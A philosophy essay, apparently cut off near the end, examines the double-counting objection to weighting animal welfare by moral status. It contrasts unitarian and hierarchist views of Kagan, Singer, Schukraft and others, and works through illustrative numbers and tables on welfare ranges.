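# Does cognitive sophistication count twice? The double-counting objection to adjusting welfare for moral status

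## Welfare range and moral status: two ways a being may count for more

A rescuer can save either a person or a mouse from a burning building, but not both. Nearly all philosophers who discuss such cases would save the person, but they disagree about why. One explanation is that the person has more to lose, since death would deprive them of decades of life, friendships and unfinished plans, and the mouse of perhaps a year of foraging and nesting. Another is that a person's welfare counts for more than an equal amount of a mouse's, so that equally severe pain is worse when a person feels it.

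The two explanations are compatible, and some philosophers accept both. But both usually rest on the fact that people have more sophisticated minds than mice, and critics object that applying both may count that fact twice. This double-counting objection matters whenever someone compares the interests of very different beings, as a charity does when it divides its money between farmed chickens and farmed fish. Everyday phrases such as "a human life is worth more" fit either explanation, so the discussion needs more precise terms.

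### Standing, status and welfare

A being has moral standing if it counts morally for its own sake, however little. A coffee mug has no standing, to use Jason Schukraft's example from Rethink Priorities' *Comparisons of capacity for welfare and moral status across species*, a study of how to divide charitable resources among animals. Someone who breaks the mug may wrong its owner but cannot wrong the mug. Sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, is very likely enough for standing. Philosophers disagree more about whether agency, the capacity to have aims and act on them, would be enough without sentience.

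A being either has moral standing or lacks it, while moral status is how much, or in what way, a being with standing counts. This form of the distinction comes from the philosopher Shelly Kagan, as Jeff Sebo explains in his review of Kagan's book *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019). Some writers use "status" for the strength of a being's rights, but in the debate about double counting it mostly means, more narrowly, how much a given unit of the being's welfare matters.

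Welfare, or well-being, is whatever is ultimately good or bad for a being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry contrasts it with the serenity of a Vermeer painting, which is a kind of goodness but isn't good for the painting. Welfare can be negative, as it is for someone in unrelieved agony.

A being's welfare range is the span between the best and the worst its life can go at a time. Many sources, including Rethink Priorities, call this "capacity for welfare". The width of the range depends on which possibilities "can" includes. Take a pig that will spend her whole life in a gestation crate, a stall too small to turn around in. If "can" covers only what will actually happen to her, her life can only go badly, and the range leaves out what makes her confinement a tragedy, which is that her life could go so much better. If it covers anything imaginable, including a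 god giving her the mind of a superintelligent machine, the range becomes too wide to help us decide how to treat real pigs. Rethink Priorities therefore limits the range to the normal variation of typical members of the species.

Realized welfare is how well or badly a life actually goes. A being with a wide welfare range might spend its whole life near the middle of that range, so a wide range guarantees neither great happiness nor great misery. Lifespan is also separate from welfare range, since an animal with a narrower range at any one moment may accumulate more welfare over sixty years than an animal with a wider range does over two.

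A rescuer needs to know the welfare at stake, which is how much each being would gain or lose in the case at hand. This can be far smaller than the being's welfare range. A person may have a range many times that of a mouse and still have less at stake, if the choice is between sparing the person a mild headache and sparing the mouse a slow death in a trap. The range limits how much could be at stake but is otherwise only a rough guide to it.

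### What welfare consists in

How far a sophisticated mind widens the range depends on what welfare is, and philosophers usually sort the answers into three families.

According to hedonism, a being's welfare is the balance of its pleasure over its pain. Jeremy Bentham measured each experience by its intensity and duration. John Stuart Mill added quality, holding that some pleasures are by nature more valuable than others.

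According to desire theories, a being fares well to the extent that it gets what it wants. On this view, someone who wants to write a great novel but only hallucinates having written one has missed something, however pleasant the hallucination.

Objective-list theories hold that certain things are good for a being in their own right, including some besides pleasant experience and satisfied desire, such as knowledge or friendship. Critics find such lists elitist because they may include goods that some people neither enjoy nor want.

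The link between cognition and welfare is easiest to see in objective list theories of welfare, whose lists may include goods such as friendship and wisdom. A human being can have both, but a solitary octopus probably cannot have friendship, and a frog cannot have wisdom if wisdom requires theoretical reflection.

The matter is less clear for a hedonist. The philosopher Peter Singer, whom Rethink Priorities quotes, argues that a human dying of cancer is likely to suffer more than a mouse would, because the human anticipates, remembers and understands what is happening. But understanding can also soften pain. A patient at the doctor's knows that the procedure is worth it and will soon be over, while a dog at the vet's knows neither. Schukraft answers that such cases concern how much pain a being actually feels, while the welfare range concerns how much it could feel, and a mind capable of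 both physical and emotional torment could suffer more. That seems right about the range, but it does not settle much about rescue cases, which depend on the welfare actually at stake. In those cases, a dog that doesn't understand what is happening may well suffer more than a human who does.

Desire theories leave the most doubt about whether sophisticated minds have a wider welfare range. Human desires are more complex than those of other animals, but a honey bee may want to visit every flower in a meadow, and a praying mantis may want to mate more strongly than any human wants anything. Most theories of welfare allow species to differ in welfare range, and several imply that sophisticated minds have a wider one, but none can determine how large the difference is without a lot of evidence about the animals themselves.

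### Unitarians and hierarchists

Singer's principle of equal consideration of interests gives equal weight to similar interests, whoever has them, so a pain of a given intensity and duration is equally bad in a human and a mouse. Kagan calls this kind of view unitarianism because it holds that all beings with moral standing share the same moral status. Unitarianism concerns how far morality extends and leaves most of its content open. A unitarian may be a utilitarian, who adds up everyone's pleasures and pains, or may believe in rights that protect a mouse and a person alike.

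Equal consideration does not lead to equal treatment, and it does not require choosing at random between a human and a mouse in a burning building. In *Animal Liberation*, a page of answers to common questions about his book of that name, Singer (2010) says he would save the human in almost all cases. He bases this preference on what each individual stands to lose, not on species membership. A normal human past infancy can see herself as the same being who existed yesterday and will exist next year. Death cuts off her plans for the distant future, whereas a mouse, if it has any sense of its own future, probably looks only a little way ahead. Singer also counts the grief of the human's family, though this concerns their welfare rather than hers. He allows that saving the human might not be better if brain damage had left her irreversibly unconscious.

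Elizabeth Harman, another unitarian whom Rethink Priorities cites, reasons the same way about the sudden, painless deaths of a person and a cat. Both lose future happiness, but the person also loses her projects, the shape she wanted her life to have, and the chance to say goodbye, so death harms her more.

Hierarchists, of whom Kagan is the best known, hold that moral status comes in degrees, so that equal interests can count unequally. Harry Lloyd, a unitarian, defines the version most relevant here in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities* (2021) as the claim that, other things being equal, a harm is morally worse when a typical human suffers it than when a lower animal suffers a harm of the same severity. The same goes for benefits. Kagan gives the example of a human and a mouse with equally painful toothaches, and thinks it more important to relieve the human's.

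Hierarchists and unitarians disagree about whether equally painful experiences matter equally. A hierarchist can accept all that Singer and Harman say about what the person would lose in the fire, and then give each unit of that loss extra weight. A unitarian counts the same losses without the extra weight. Both views recommend saving the person from the burning building, so that case can't distinguish them. Using the phrase "higher moral status" doesn't distinguish them either. As Sebo notes in his review of *How to Count Animals, more or less*, Kagan allows that a unitarian might use the phrase as shorthand for the fact that humans regularly have more at stake than mice. Only cases with equal welfare at stake on both sides separate the views, and such cases are hard to construct and even harder to imagine accurately.

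Hierarchists accept that animals have moral standing. In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, Kagan (2018) calls the present treatment of animals a moral horror that his view does nothing to excuse. He thinks animals count for less than people, but for far more than people usually assume.

### The status adjustment

A simple formula puts both camps on the same page:

value = status × welfare

Here "welfare" is the amount a being gains or loses, and "status" is a number from 0 (no moral standing) to 1 (the highest status). Rethink Priorities calls welfare multiplied by status "status-adjusted welfare".

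Suppose, with invented numbers, that the person would lose 100 units of welfare by dying in the fire and the mouse would lose 5. A hierarchist who gives the person a status of 1 and the mouse a status of 0.2 values these losses at 100 and 1. A unitarian gives both a status of 1 and values the losses at 100 and 5. Both would save the person over one mouse, but the unitarian thinks the deaths of 20 mice are as bad as the death of the person, while the hierarchist thinks it takes 100. They can also disagree about a single mouse when less is at stake. If the choice is between sparing the person 3 units of pain and sparing the mouse 5, the unitarian helps the mouse, while the hierarchist values the mouse's pain at only 1 and helps the person.

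The adjustment changes nothing for a unitarian, who holds that every being with standing has the same status. If that status is 1, status-adjusted welfare equals welfare. Setting it at 0.5 instead would halve every value without changing any comparison, because only the ratios between statuses affect a choice. The ceiling of 1 therefore matters little. If beings with a higher status than humans turned up, a possibility Kagan accepts, a hierarchist would only have to rescale the numbers.

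Counting mice against a person assumes that welfare adds up across individuals, and not every hierarchist agrees. Jean Kazez suggests that it might make sense to save one chimpanzee over a boatload of squirrels, because no number of squirrel lives contains what a chimpanzee's life contains. Rethink Priorities replies that if happiness is the only good in question, it is hard to see why the slight happiness of enough squirrels should never outweigh the greater happiness of one chimpanzee, or where on the scale the unbridgeable gap would fall. This reply is good against a hedonist but has less force against someone who holds an objective-list theory of welfare, who can say that the chimpanzee has goods of a kind that squirrels lack.

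### Kagan's abstract argument for hierarchy

Why believe that status varies at all? Much of Kagan's case rests on verdicts about particular examples, but his 2018 essay also contains a short general argument that needs none of them. It starts from the features that give a being moral standing in the first place. These come in degrees: a fly has minimal agency and perhaps some sentience, while a person has a rich emotional life and can act on long and complicated plans. Kagan then adds a presumption. If having these features is what makes a being count, one would expect a being with more of them to count for more, "absent some special explanation" of why it does not. It follows that people have a higher status than animals, and that some animals have a higher status than others. (Exactly which features raise status, and by how much, is a further question.)

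The presumption is weaker than it may look. Kagan does not claim that status must rise with every increase in capacity. That claim would be awkward for him, because ordinary adults differ in their psychological capacities and most people reject the idea that they differ in status too. To explain why such adults share the same status, he suggests that moral rules have to suit agents with limited knowledge and motivation, who cannot reliably sort beings into many grades. The best rules would then recognise perhaps half a dozen levels of status, with all normal adult humans on a single level. Kagan concedes that the same reasoning could in principle leave only one level for everybody, which is unitarianism. He thinks this unlikely, because people can tell some kinds of being apart easily, such as a person and a fish.

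A unitarian may prefer a different explanation. Many all-or-nothing entitlements depend on features that come in degrees. The right to vote depends on age, for example, but a citizen of sixty has no more votes than a citizen of twenty. Moral status might work the same way: sentience would give a being moral status, but greater sentience would not raise that status. Kagan can fairly ask why moral status should work like the right to vote, and the comparison alone does not answer that question. It does show that degrees in the underlying features do not by themselves produce degrees of status.

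"Count for more" is also ambiguous. Unitarians already agree that a being with richer capacities usually counts for more in the sense that more welfare is at stake when something happens to it. If the presumption required only that, Singer could accept it and remain a unitarian. Hierarchy needs the stronger sense, in which each unit of the being's welfare also gets more weight. The observation that the features of standing come in degrees fits both senses equally well. In his review of *How to Count Animals, more or less*, Sebo allows that a rescuer should perhaps favour a human over a mouse because the human has more well-being at stake, but he refuses to give that well-being greater weight as well. He cites his commitment to equal consideration and his distrust of human intuitions about animals.

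## Stating the objection: when weighing a capacity twice is a mistake

In *How to Count Animals, more or less, by Shelly Kagan*, Sebo comes close to the double-counting objection when he refuses to give the human's welfare extra weight. But as a unitarian, he would reject a status weight whatever its source. A critic who objects to double counting can leave open whether some beings' welfare deserves extra weight. She claims only that the human's richer mind has already raised the stakes, so it cannot also be a reason to give those stakes extra weight.

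Sebo's review was online by February 2020 and was printed in the journal *Mind* in 2021. Also in 2020, in a report for Rethink Priorities, Schukraft used the term "double-counting" to object to a particular claim about where moral status comes from.

### Two readings of Kagan and Vallentyne

Schukraft attributes this claim to Kagan and to Peter Vallentyne, another hierarchist. Both hold that a being has moral standing because it has capacities for welfare and rational choice, and that moral status comes in degrees because these capacities do.

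Their claim could mean that a wide welfare range itself raises a being's status. On this reading, each unit of a person's welfare counts for more because so much welfare is possible for her, including from deep friendships and scientific understanding. The claim could instead mean that certain psychological capacities, such as self-awareness and long-term planning, raise status directly and also happen to widen the range. Beings with high status would then tend to have wide ranges, but the range itself would contribute nothing to their status.

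Schukraft thinks there is a risk of double counting if the range itself raises status. Even without considering status, a life with more good things in it is already more valuable than a life with fewer. He sees no clear reason why being more valuable should also give the richer life a higher status, and so still more value. For example, the person's friendships count once as part of what makes her life go well. If her capacity for friendship also widens her range, and the wider range raises her status, then that capacity adds weight to everything else that happens to her, even things unrelated to friendship, such as a toothache.

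In a passage that Rethink Priorities quotes, Vallentyne argues that a typical human can feel at least as much pleasure and pain as a mouse, and presumably much more. Humans have more of the relevant neurons and receptors, he says, and their greater cognitive capacities amplify both feelings. If the capacity for welfare also determines moral status, then those extra neurons count twice, by increasing both the amount of pain a human can feel and the weight of each unit of it.

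Kagan's view is less clear. He writes that more advanced capacities make more valuable forms of life possible, and that the higher status rests on "those very capacities". This suggests that the capacities raise status directly. But Sebo's summary of the book's fifth chapter lists the capacity for well-being itself among the features that raise status, alongside agency, what a being could become and what it could have been. *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?* (Brouwer and van der Deijl, 2020) describes the same chapter a little differently, presenting welfare and agency as two ways of working out which psychological capacities matter for status. Kagan thinks the choice between them makes little substantive difference, especially if welfare consists of more than pleasure, and he ultimately wants a theory that allows for both.

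That may be true if the aim is only to rank animals, since a dog will probably outrank a fish either way, but it is not true of double counting. Suppose two species reason, plan and understand themselves equally well, but members of one feel everything twice as intensely. If status rises in proportion to the range, the intense species' pleasures and pains matter four times as much, because they are twice as large and each unit of them also counts twice as much. If status depends only on reasoning, planning and self-understanding, they matter twice as much. Twice seems the right answer, which supports Schukraft's own conclusion that the range should play no direct part in setting status.

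Between people and mice, however, reasoning and planning differ along with the range. Leaving the range out of status may therefore change only the explanation of the weight, not the result, because the same capacities still raise both the welfare and the weight. Whether this avoids double counting depends on why self-awareness or planning should make a unit of welfare count for more. If the reason is that these capacities make a better life possible, status still depends indirectly on the range. Kagan comes close to giving this reason when he identifies the capacities that matter by asking what more valuable lives require. If planning matters for some reason besides the good it does the planner, there is a separate reason for the extra weight.

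### Whether Kagan answers the objection

Kagan gives a chapter of his book to worries about hierarchy. Reviews by Sebo and by Brouwer and van der Deijl list the same four: that hierarchy is elitist, that superior beings would count for more than people, that severely impaired humans would count for less, and that ordinary adults would differ in status. Neither review lists double counting among these worries or reports a reply to it from elsewhere in the book. In his overview of the book, *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, Kagan names three implications that might give readers pause, and double counting is not one of them.

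Kagan comes closest to a reply in the book's fourth chapter, *Hierarchy and the Value of Outcomes*, where he argues that a given amount of well-being adds more to the goodness of an outcome when a being of higher status enjoys it. He adds that nobody can use equal consideration of interests to refute this without begging the question. He is right, because hierarchists deny equal consideration, so a unitarian who cites it only restates the disagreement. His point works against Sebo but not against the double-counting objection, which need not assume that equal interests have equal weight. Someone who raises that objection can grant that status might vary and still ask why it should vary with the same capacities that already determine how much a being stands to gain or lose.

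Kagan also imagines a case, reported by Brouwer and van der Deijl, in which a person and an animal both need help and have the same amount of well-being at stake. He is inclined to judge that it would be better to help the person. If that judgement is sound, it answers the objection, because the stakes are equal and so there must be some other reason to help the person, even if nobody can yet say what it is. Sebo, however, doubts that such judgements are reliable.

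Kagan's presumption that a being with more of the features that ground moral standing counts for more might help him too. A hierarchist could develop it by distinguishing the stakes, which measure how an event affects a being, from status, which measures how strong a claim the being has on others' concern. One capacity could bear on both.

If this argument worked, it would give a separate reason for the extra weight, but it is doubtful when applied to the capacity for welfare. That capacity seems to matter for moral standing because a being without it has nothing to gain or lose. A being with more of it has more to gain or lose, but we already count that when we measure what is at stake for the being. The argument seems stronger for agency. Kagan thinks an agent could have moral standing without any feelings, so he cannot believe that agency matters only because of the pleasure and pain it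 brings.

### The premises

The objection can be set out as an argument:

1. Sophisticated mental capacities can increase the welfare a being has at stake.
2. An accurate estimate of the welfare at stake already gives that increase its full weight.
3. Hierarchists hold that the same capacities also raise the being's status, so that each unit of its welfare gets extra weight.
4. The only reason they offer for the extra weight is that these capacities allow a being's life to go better or worse.
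5. Once a reason has received its full weight, it cannot justify any more.
6. Therefore, hierarchists have not justified the extra weight.

The objection does not imply that all beings have the same status, or that a status weight is always wrong. A hierarchist can accept every premise except the fourth, give another reason for the weight, and keep using it.

The first premise is true only in some cases. A person who understands a medical procedure may suffer less from it than a dog does, in which case her sophistication reduces what is at stake for her. If it also raises her moral status, the two effects work against each other, and she has not benefited from her sophistication twice.

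The word "accurate" matters in the second premise. Suppose a charity measures welfare only by pain, leaving out friendship, knowledge and long-term projects. If these things are part of a person's welfare, the charity has underestimated what she would lose by dying. Giving her a higher status might make up for the omission, in which case her richer mind would count only once. But it would be better to measure her welfare properly, because the status weight would also apply to her headaches, which the charity hadn't underestimated.

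The fifth premise is hard to deny outright, but a hierarchist might dispute what "full weight" means. She could hold that welfare made possible by very advanced capacities deserves more than proportionate concern, so that simply counting units of welfare undervalues it. That view is possible, but it is a claim about value that needs its own defence.

Hierarchists have most reason to contest the fourth premise, because its truth depends on how each of them justifies the weight. It is true of a hierarchist who thinks that a wide range itself raises status, but not of one who thinks that agents deserve a kind of respect that has nothing to do with how well their lives can go.

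Unitarians can stop at the second premise. Martha Nussbaum, a unitarian whom Rethink Priorities quotes, thinks that killing a chimpanzee is a different sort of thing from killing a mosquito because complex creatures have more capabilities to lose, and so can suffer more harm. She denies that this gives the species different worth in itself. The philosopher Nicolas Delon, in a discussion of the report with Schukraft, would call a view like this hierarchical, because it implies that creatures with a greater capacity for welfare give us stronger reasons to protect them, since their interests are stronger, more complex or more numerous. He thinks Singer is, by that standard, a hierarchist for all practical purposes, though Singer counts nothing twice. Delon uses "hierarchy" more broadly than Kagan does, but his example shows that we can rank a chimpanzee's life above a mosquito's without a status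 weight.

### What the second weight does to the numbers

A made-up example shows how much a second weight can matter. Suppose an index of mental sophistication, c, is 1 for a person and 0.2 for a hypothetical animal. Suppose also that welfare range and moral status are both proportional to c, in units that make the person's range and status each 1. The animal's range and status are then each 0.2.

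Suppose that the person and the animal each lose their whole range, falling from the best their lives can be at a time to the worst. The person loses 1 unit of welfare and the animal loses 0.2. The status adjustment then multiplies the animal's loss by 0.2 again:

value = status × welfare = c × c = 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

A unitarian would value the animal's loss at 0.2. If losses add up across individuals, the unitarian thinks five such animals losing everything is as bad as one person losing everything, while the hierarchist thinks it takes 25.

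Suppose they suffer equally intense pains of the same length, and each pain lowers the sufferer's welfare by 0.1 units. That loss is half of the animal's welfare range but only a tenth of the person's. After the status adjustment, the person's pain counts 0.1 and the animal's counts 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and c enters the calculation only once, through status.

| Case | Person's loss | Animal's loss | Animal's loss after status adjustment | Person's loss compared with animal's, for a unitarian | Person's loss compared with animal's, for a hierarchist |
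|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each loses its whole range | 1 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 5 times as bad | 25 times as bad |
| Equally intense pains | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | Equally bad | 5 times as bad |

The status adjustment divides the animal's figure by five in both cases. The ratio reaches 25 only because the animal already had a fifth as much to lose. So a hierarchist who thinks that a person's toothache matters five times as much as the animal's equally painful one, and who gives each being the same status in every comparison, has to accept the ratio of 25 as well. A critic who finds that ratio excessive should therefore explain what is wrong with the fivefold status adjustment.

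The critic can still object to the 5 in the toothache case. Nothing is counted twice there, but the person has no more at stake than the animal. If having more at stake was the only reason for the status weight, the weight is redundant when each being loses its whole range and unsupported when their pains are equal. The objection is therefore as serious for the hierarchist's simplest cases as for those where c is squared.

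Kagan would not make status strictly proportional to c, since he expects only a handful of levels. In a tentative example from *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, dogs, pigs and parrots share one level, and rabbits, cows and squirrels a lower one. A pig and a parrot would then have the same status, so differences in their sophistication would affect the comparison only through welfare. A pig and a rabbit would also differ in status, so the pig's greater sophistication could count twice. Grouping beings into levels therefore makes double weighting less common, but does not justify it between a pig and a rabbit, or between a person and a pig.

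### When one fact can count twice

There are two ways to arrive at 0.04 wrongly, and they call for different remedies.

One mistake is a bookkeeping error, in which the same quantity is entered twice under different names. Suppose a charity asks people how much an animal matters compared with a person, and they answer 0.2 because they are thinking of how much less its life can contain. The charity records this as the animal's moral status and multiplies it by a welfare range of 0.2, which measures the same thing. This could easily happen, since, in Schukraft's experience, many conversations that are supposed to be about moral status are really about capacity for welfare. To correct the error, the charity only has to find out what people meant by 0.2 and use the figure once.

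A hierarchist who multiplies 0.2 by 0.2 on purpose has not made this mistake. One figure represents how much the animal can lose and the other how much each unit of its loss matters, though both depend on the animal's mental sophistication. If she has made a different mistake, it is applying two weights for only one reason, which checking her arithmetic won't reveal.

One fact can properly count twice when it supplies two reasons. Suppose a workshop pays its workers £2 a shirt. A novice sews 5 shirts an hour and earns £10, while an experienced worker sews 10 and earns £20. The owner then doubles the experienced worker's rate to £4, so she earns £40 an hour, four times the novice's pay for twice the output. If he raised the rate because experienced workers sew more shirts, he made a mistake, since paying by the shirt already rewards them for that. If he raised it because they also train the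 novices, the higher rate may be fair. Her experience counts twice and her pay is the same whichever reason he had.

Prioritarians, for example, hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. If a patient is in constant pain, an effective treatment would do her a great deal of good. The pain also makes her badly off, so a prioritarian gives each unit of that good extra weight. One may reject prioritarianism, but the prioritarian does not miscount by using her pain in both places. He believes that the worse off have a more urgent claim to help, which is a different reason from the size of the benefit.

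Delon suspects that the problem lies in the idea of status-adjusted welfare itself. Schukraft defines moral status as the degree to which others must weigh a being's interests or experiences. Delon objects that this definition assumes that status determines how much interests matter, when the nature of the interests might determine it instead. On his view, a being's greater capacity for welfare can strengthen our obligations to it, but that capacity cannot then also determine how much its interests count.

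Delon is right that the formula leaves room for a second weight, but it does not require one, since a unitarian can enter the same status for every being. He accepts Schukraft's point that status-adjusted welfare would avoid double counting if the characteristics that set status were distinct from those that set the welfare range, though he finds it hard to see why such characteristics would matter. Distinct characteristics would be enough, but a hierarchist does not need them. The experienced worker's higher rate can be fair even though her experience also explains why she sews more shirts. Similarly, planning could both improve a person's life and raise her status, as long as it raises her status for a reason other than the improvement.

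Schukraft also tells Delon that double counting, together with the worry that Kagan's hierarchy is arbitrary, is a decent reason to reject Kagan's view. Double counting alone only gives us a reason to withhold the second weight until someone justifies it, and to reject it if nobody can.

One way to test a proposed justification is to imagine that the stakes are equal. If the novice and the experienced worker both sewed 10 shirts an hour, the owner could no longer defend the higher rate by saying that experienced workers sew more, but he could still defend it by pointing to the training they give. A hierarchist defending the status weight must likewise explain why a person's toothache matters more than an animal's equally painful one, without relying on anything else the person might lose.

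## First check: which capacities appear in both figures

Suppose a charity reads that a chicken's welfare range is a third of a human's. It intends to halve that figure because it thinks chickens' limited ability to reason and plan gives them a lower moral status. It should first find out whether the chicken's limited reasoning is part of why the figure is only a third.

The check compares two lists, one of every capacity that raised or lowered the welfare figure and one of every capacity that supposedly raises status. An overlap is not necessarily a mistake, since one fact can supply two reasons, but the hierarchist needs a second reason for each capacity on both lists. Some capacities are on the welfare list because a theory of welfare implies that they make some good possible, as the ability to form attachments makes friendship possible. It is easier to overlook capacities that were included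 because researchers treat them as evidence of something they can't measure directly, such as how intensely an animal feels pain.

Some figures can't be broken down. Rethink Priorities' *How to measure capacity for welfare and moral status*, the sequel to Schukraft's first report, describes a survey in which the blogger Scott Alexander asked 50 people how the lives of various animals compared in value with a human life. The median answer was that 500 chickens equaled one human. When someone repeated the survey with 263 people, the median was 25 chickens. Both answers may already combine welfare and status, so the charity shouldn't multiply either by a status weight.

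A thought experiment of Kagan's, which Schukraft also reports, isolates welfare better. Kagan asks how much of your human life you would give up for an extra lifetime as a fly. An average human life lasts more than 28,000 days, and he wouldn't give up even one, so he concludes that a fly's life contains less than a ten-thousandth of the welfare in a person's. Status presumably makes no difference to what a life is like from the inside, so it shouldn't affect his answer. But the fly's lack of thought, friends and projects does. If Kagan then gives the fly a low status because it lacks the capacities for these things, that lack lowers the fly's value a second time.

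### Whether thinking makes pain worse

The entries for pain and pleasure are the hardest to fill in, because it is unclear whether a sophisticated mind feels more or less. If it can feel more, as Singer and Vallentyne think, cognition belongs on the welfare list even for a strict hedonist. Vallentyne, who is not a hedonist, adds in a passage that Rethink Priorities quotes that typical humans also have greater capacities for whatever else well-being includes, such as accomplishments and relationships. On his view, the overlap with status is therefore very large.

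Less understanding can also make pain worse, as with the dog at the vet who doesn't know that its pain will end. Donald Broom, an animal welfare scientist whom Schukraft quotes, thinks that sophisticated cognition can either increase or reduce suffering. An animal with a sophisticated brain may find a pain more disturbing because it understands that the pain signals serious danger, but it may also work out that the pain won't last. So a person might suffer more than a fish from some pains and less from others. Cognition may also affect pleasure in both ways. Schukraft suspects that his dog enjoys her treats more than he enjoys his ice cream, partly because he feels guilty about eating it.

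Schukraft also gives an evolutionary argument that clever animals may feel less pain. Pain teaches an animal what to avoid and how to recover from injury. But intense pain distracts the animal and puts it at a disadvantage, so natural selection should favour pain that is only as intense as the lesson requires. A good learner can learn from a weaker signal than a poor learner needs. Humans are among the best learners, so their pains might be the least intense of any animal's, on average. The argument is weakest where it assumes that good learners need only weak signals. As Schukraft acknowledges in a note, cleverness might instead help an animal learn less regular patterns, such as avoiding something that hurts it only now and then.

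He answers all these dampening arguments as he answered the one about the dog at the vet, by saying that they concern actual suffering and not the range. That works for the dog, since understanding a procedure doesn't stop a person from suffering terribly on another occasion. It works less well for the evolutionary argument, because a species that has never needed strong signals may not have evolved the ability to produce them, and then its range would be narrower too. A hedonist therefore has to ask whether cognition raises or lowers the welfare figure, as well as whether it affects it.

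### Five capacities under three theories

Abstract thought clearly adds to welfare on an objective-list theory, since knowledge and wisdom depend on it. In a passage that Rethink Priorities quotes, Kagan mentions sweeping scientific theories and a deeper appreciation of art and nature. On a desire theory, abstract thought lets a person want things that a mouse cannot, such as a proof or a fairer constitution. Some philosophers also infer a wider welfare range from the number of human desires. But Derek Parfit's example of an addict, who craves a drug every few minutes and always gets it, suggests that satisfying more desires doesn't make a life better. For a simple hedonist, abstract thought matters only if it affects how intense feelings can be. Mill's hedonism differs because his higher pleasures require abstract thought.

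Planning affects welfare mostly over time. It makes long-term achievements possible, which may be goods on an objective-list theory. It also allows for distant aims, whose success or failure matters on a desire theory. A hedonist can count the hope and dread that come with looking ahead. Because the welfare range concerns a single moment, a figure for it may leave out much of this, but an estimate of what someone would lose by dying should include it.

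Self-awareness makes shame and pride possible. Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table* explains that, under hedonism, whether this widens the welfare range depends on whether feelings add up. If the worst pain together with the worst shame is worse than the pain alone, a being that can feel shame can fare worse than one that can't. If the worst pain takes up all of a being's attention, shame makes no difference at the bottom of the range, though it may still make an ordinary day worse. Fischer and his colleagues doubt that negative feelings add up but don't rule it out. Self-awareness has a clearer role on the other theories, because it gives a person desires about who she becomes and because self-knowledge may be a good in itself.

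Social attachment raises the same question about adding up, here for grief and affection. On a desire theory, it makes a being's welfare depend partly on what happens to those it cares about, and on an objective-list theory, it makes love and friendship possible. It doesn't always accompany intelligence, since octopuses are clever but solitary. Not all hierarchists count it towards status. Kagan's list, as Schukraft reports it, is abstract thought, creativity, long-term planning, self-awareness, normative evaluation and self-governance, but David DeGrazia includes sociability in his, and Kazez includes nurturing.

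All three of these philosophers count autonomy or self-governance towards status. Whether the welfare figure also includes it depends on the theory of welfare. Many objective-list theories count it as a good in its own right. On a desire theory, a woman who wants to run her own life fares worse under another person's control, but a caged hen's desire to get out might be just as strong. A simple hedonist counts only the frustration or satisfaction that the woman or the hen feels.

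Objective-list theories therefore include all five capacities in the welfare figure, but their effect on its size may be modest. The philosopher Bob Fischer argues for this in Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates*, using the case of Tim, who is suffering extreme torture but still has friends, love and knowledge. Surely these goods do not make his welfare positive on balance. If pain can take Tim as far below zero as pleasure can take him above it, his other goods must be worth less than half the distance between his worst pain and his greatest pleasure. Adding them therefore makes his range at most 1.5 times as wide as it is on hedonism. The limit rises to 2 if we allow that torture may destroy some goods, such as the exercise of autonomy, and to 3 if we also count bad things besides pain, such as the violation itself. If a chicken's range is 0.1 of a human's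 on hedonism, it might therefore be about 0.03 on an objective-list theory.

This argument relies on a judgement about the fairly ordinary goods in Tim's life, but his range depends on the most love or knowledge he could have. It is less obvious that those amounts could never outweigh the torture. Fischer also suggests a more cautious limit of 10, which partly allows for that doubt.

### Kagan's four grounds of status

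Sebo finds four grounds of moral status in Kagan's book. Two of them, agency and the capacity for well-being, raise a being's status directly. The other two, the status it could come to have and the status it could have had, amplify its present status to some degree.

The capacity for well-being overlaps with the welfare figure on every theory of welfare, because it is the same thing as the welfare range. If Kagan means only that the same psychological capacities ground both moral status and the capacity for well-being, the overlap depends on which capacities those are. Agency includes planning and autonomy, so how much of it the welfare figure already includes also depends on the theory. Agency may also matter for reasons other than the agent's welfare.

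The table sets the features that hierarchists cite against what a welfare figure may already include.

| Feature said to raise status | Simple hedonism | Desire theories | Objective-list theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity for well-being | Included | Included | Included |
| Abstract thought | Only if it affects intensity | Perhaps, through complex desires | Included, through knowledge |
| Planning | Through hope and dread | Included, through distant aims | Included, through achievement |
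| Self-awareness | Only if shame or pride widens the range | Perhaps, through desires about oneself | Included, through self-knowledge |
| Social attachment (DeGrazia, Kazez) | Only if grief or affection widens the range | Perhaps, through desires about others | Included, through friendship and love |
| Autonomy | Only through feelings such as frustration | Perhaps, through the desire to run one's own life | Included, as a good in itself |
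| Potential capacities | As future welfare | As future welfare | As future welfare |
| Capacities the being could have had | Not included | Not included | Not included |

Potential is easy to miss. A newborn baby can't reason or plan but will probably learn to. Vallentyne distinguishes a capacity, which a being can use now, from a potential, which it must first develop. Most adults, for example, have the potential to play a simple piano piece, but few have the capacity. A welfare range based on present capacities leaves out the baby's potential, but an estimate of what she would lose by dying includes it, because that loss includes the friendships and discoveries of her adult life. If the potential for these also raises her status, and that status multiplies the loss, her future counts twice, as welfare and as status.

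A hierarchist could avoid this by weighting each year of the baby's life by the status she will have in that year. That approach fits Sebo's summary, in which a being's status at a time depends on its features at that time. Her present potential could then add weight only to what happens to her as a baby, such as a painful ear infection, and not to the loss of her adult years, because that loss already includes the abilities she would have had. The hierarchist would still have to explain why future abilities should make a present earache matter more.

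Capacities that a being could have had do not overlap with its welfare. Kagan thinks that a man who can never reason because of a brain injury at birth has a higher status than an animal with the same abilities, because he could have developed the capacities of a person. But this fact doesn't add to what he now stands to gain or lose. (If a treatment could still give him those capacities, they would be potential ones, and his future welfare would reflect them.) This ground for higher status is therefore the least open to the double-counting objection, though Brouwer and van der Deijl think it may concede more to speciesists than most animal ethicists would like.

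The large overlap is unsurprising, since philosophers often draw both lists from the same features. In Rethink Priorities' second report, Schukraft proposes estimating animals' overall moral value by scoring them on a single list of features, including self-awareness, planning, autonomy, abstract thought and sociability. This avoids double counting if each feature affects the result only once. Double counting arises when someone scores the same features separately for welfare and for status, then multiplies the two scores.

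### Cognition inside a published estimate

The overlap is smallest on simple hedonism, but applying a status weight to a hedonist's figures may still count cognition twice. Nobody can directly measure how intensely an animal feels, so the estimates may rely on cognition more than the theory requires.

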